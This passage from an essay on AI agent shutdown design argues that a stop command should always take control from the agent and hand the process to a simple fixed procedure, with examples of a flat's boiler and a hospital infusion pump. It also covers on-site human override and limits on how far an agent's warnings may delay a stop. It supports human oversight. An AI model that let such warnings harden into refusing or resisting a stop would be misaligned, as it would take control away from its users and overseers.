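For an agent, this means separating the command to stop from the procedure that carries it out. The command always works and immediately takes control away from the agent. A simple program that doesn't use the agent's models then brings the process to a state that needs no further decisions, so nobody has to judge in the moment whether stopping is safe. In the flat, it closes the water valve and leaves the boiler off. In the hospital, it holds the pump at its present rate and keeps the alarm sounding until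 a nurse takes over. The developer writes this procedure, the operator checks that it suits the site, and a regulator can set minimum requirements on behalf of people like the neighbour.

The user can still decide beforehand whether the program should call the neighbour or a plumber. The agent can warn her before she confirms, provided a fixed time limit keeps the warning from becoming a refusal. She may also want to bind herself, so that a sleepy tap on the phone doesn't undo a plan she made carefully. Under the Model Spec, if a user has told the model not to let her order sweets on impulse and then asks for a cake, the model checks with her first and orders the cake if she confirms. thezvi thinks users should be able to bind themselves more firmly than that. For a stop command, though, a single question is about as much resistance as a designer should allow, because the user may have learned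 something since she made the plan.

A fixed procedure can be wrong. Cruise's rule about pulling over, for example, was wrong when a woman was under the car. Someone on site who can see what is happening should therefore be able to interrupt the procedure and take over, as a nurse can with a pump. That person needs training and the authority to act without first calling the developer.

At some sites, the developer and the operator won't find any procedure that stays safe until help arrives. For example, the pump's syringe might run out after 40 minutes while the only nurse on the night ward is busy for an hour. The hospital then has to fit a larger syringe, hire a second nurse or have staff set the dose instead of the agent.
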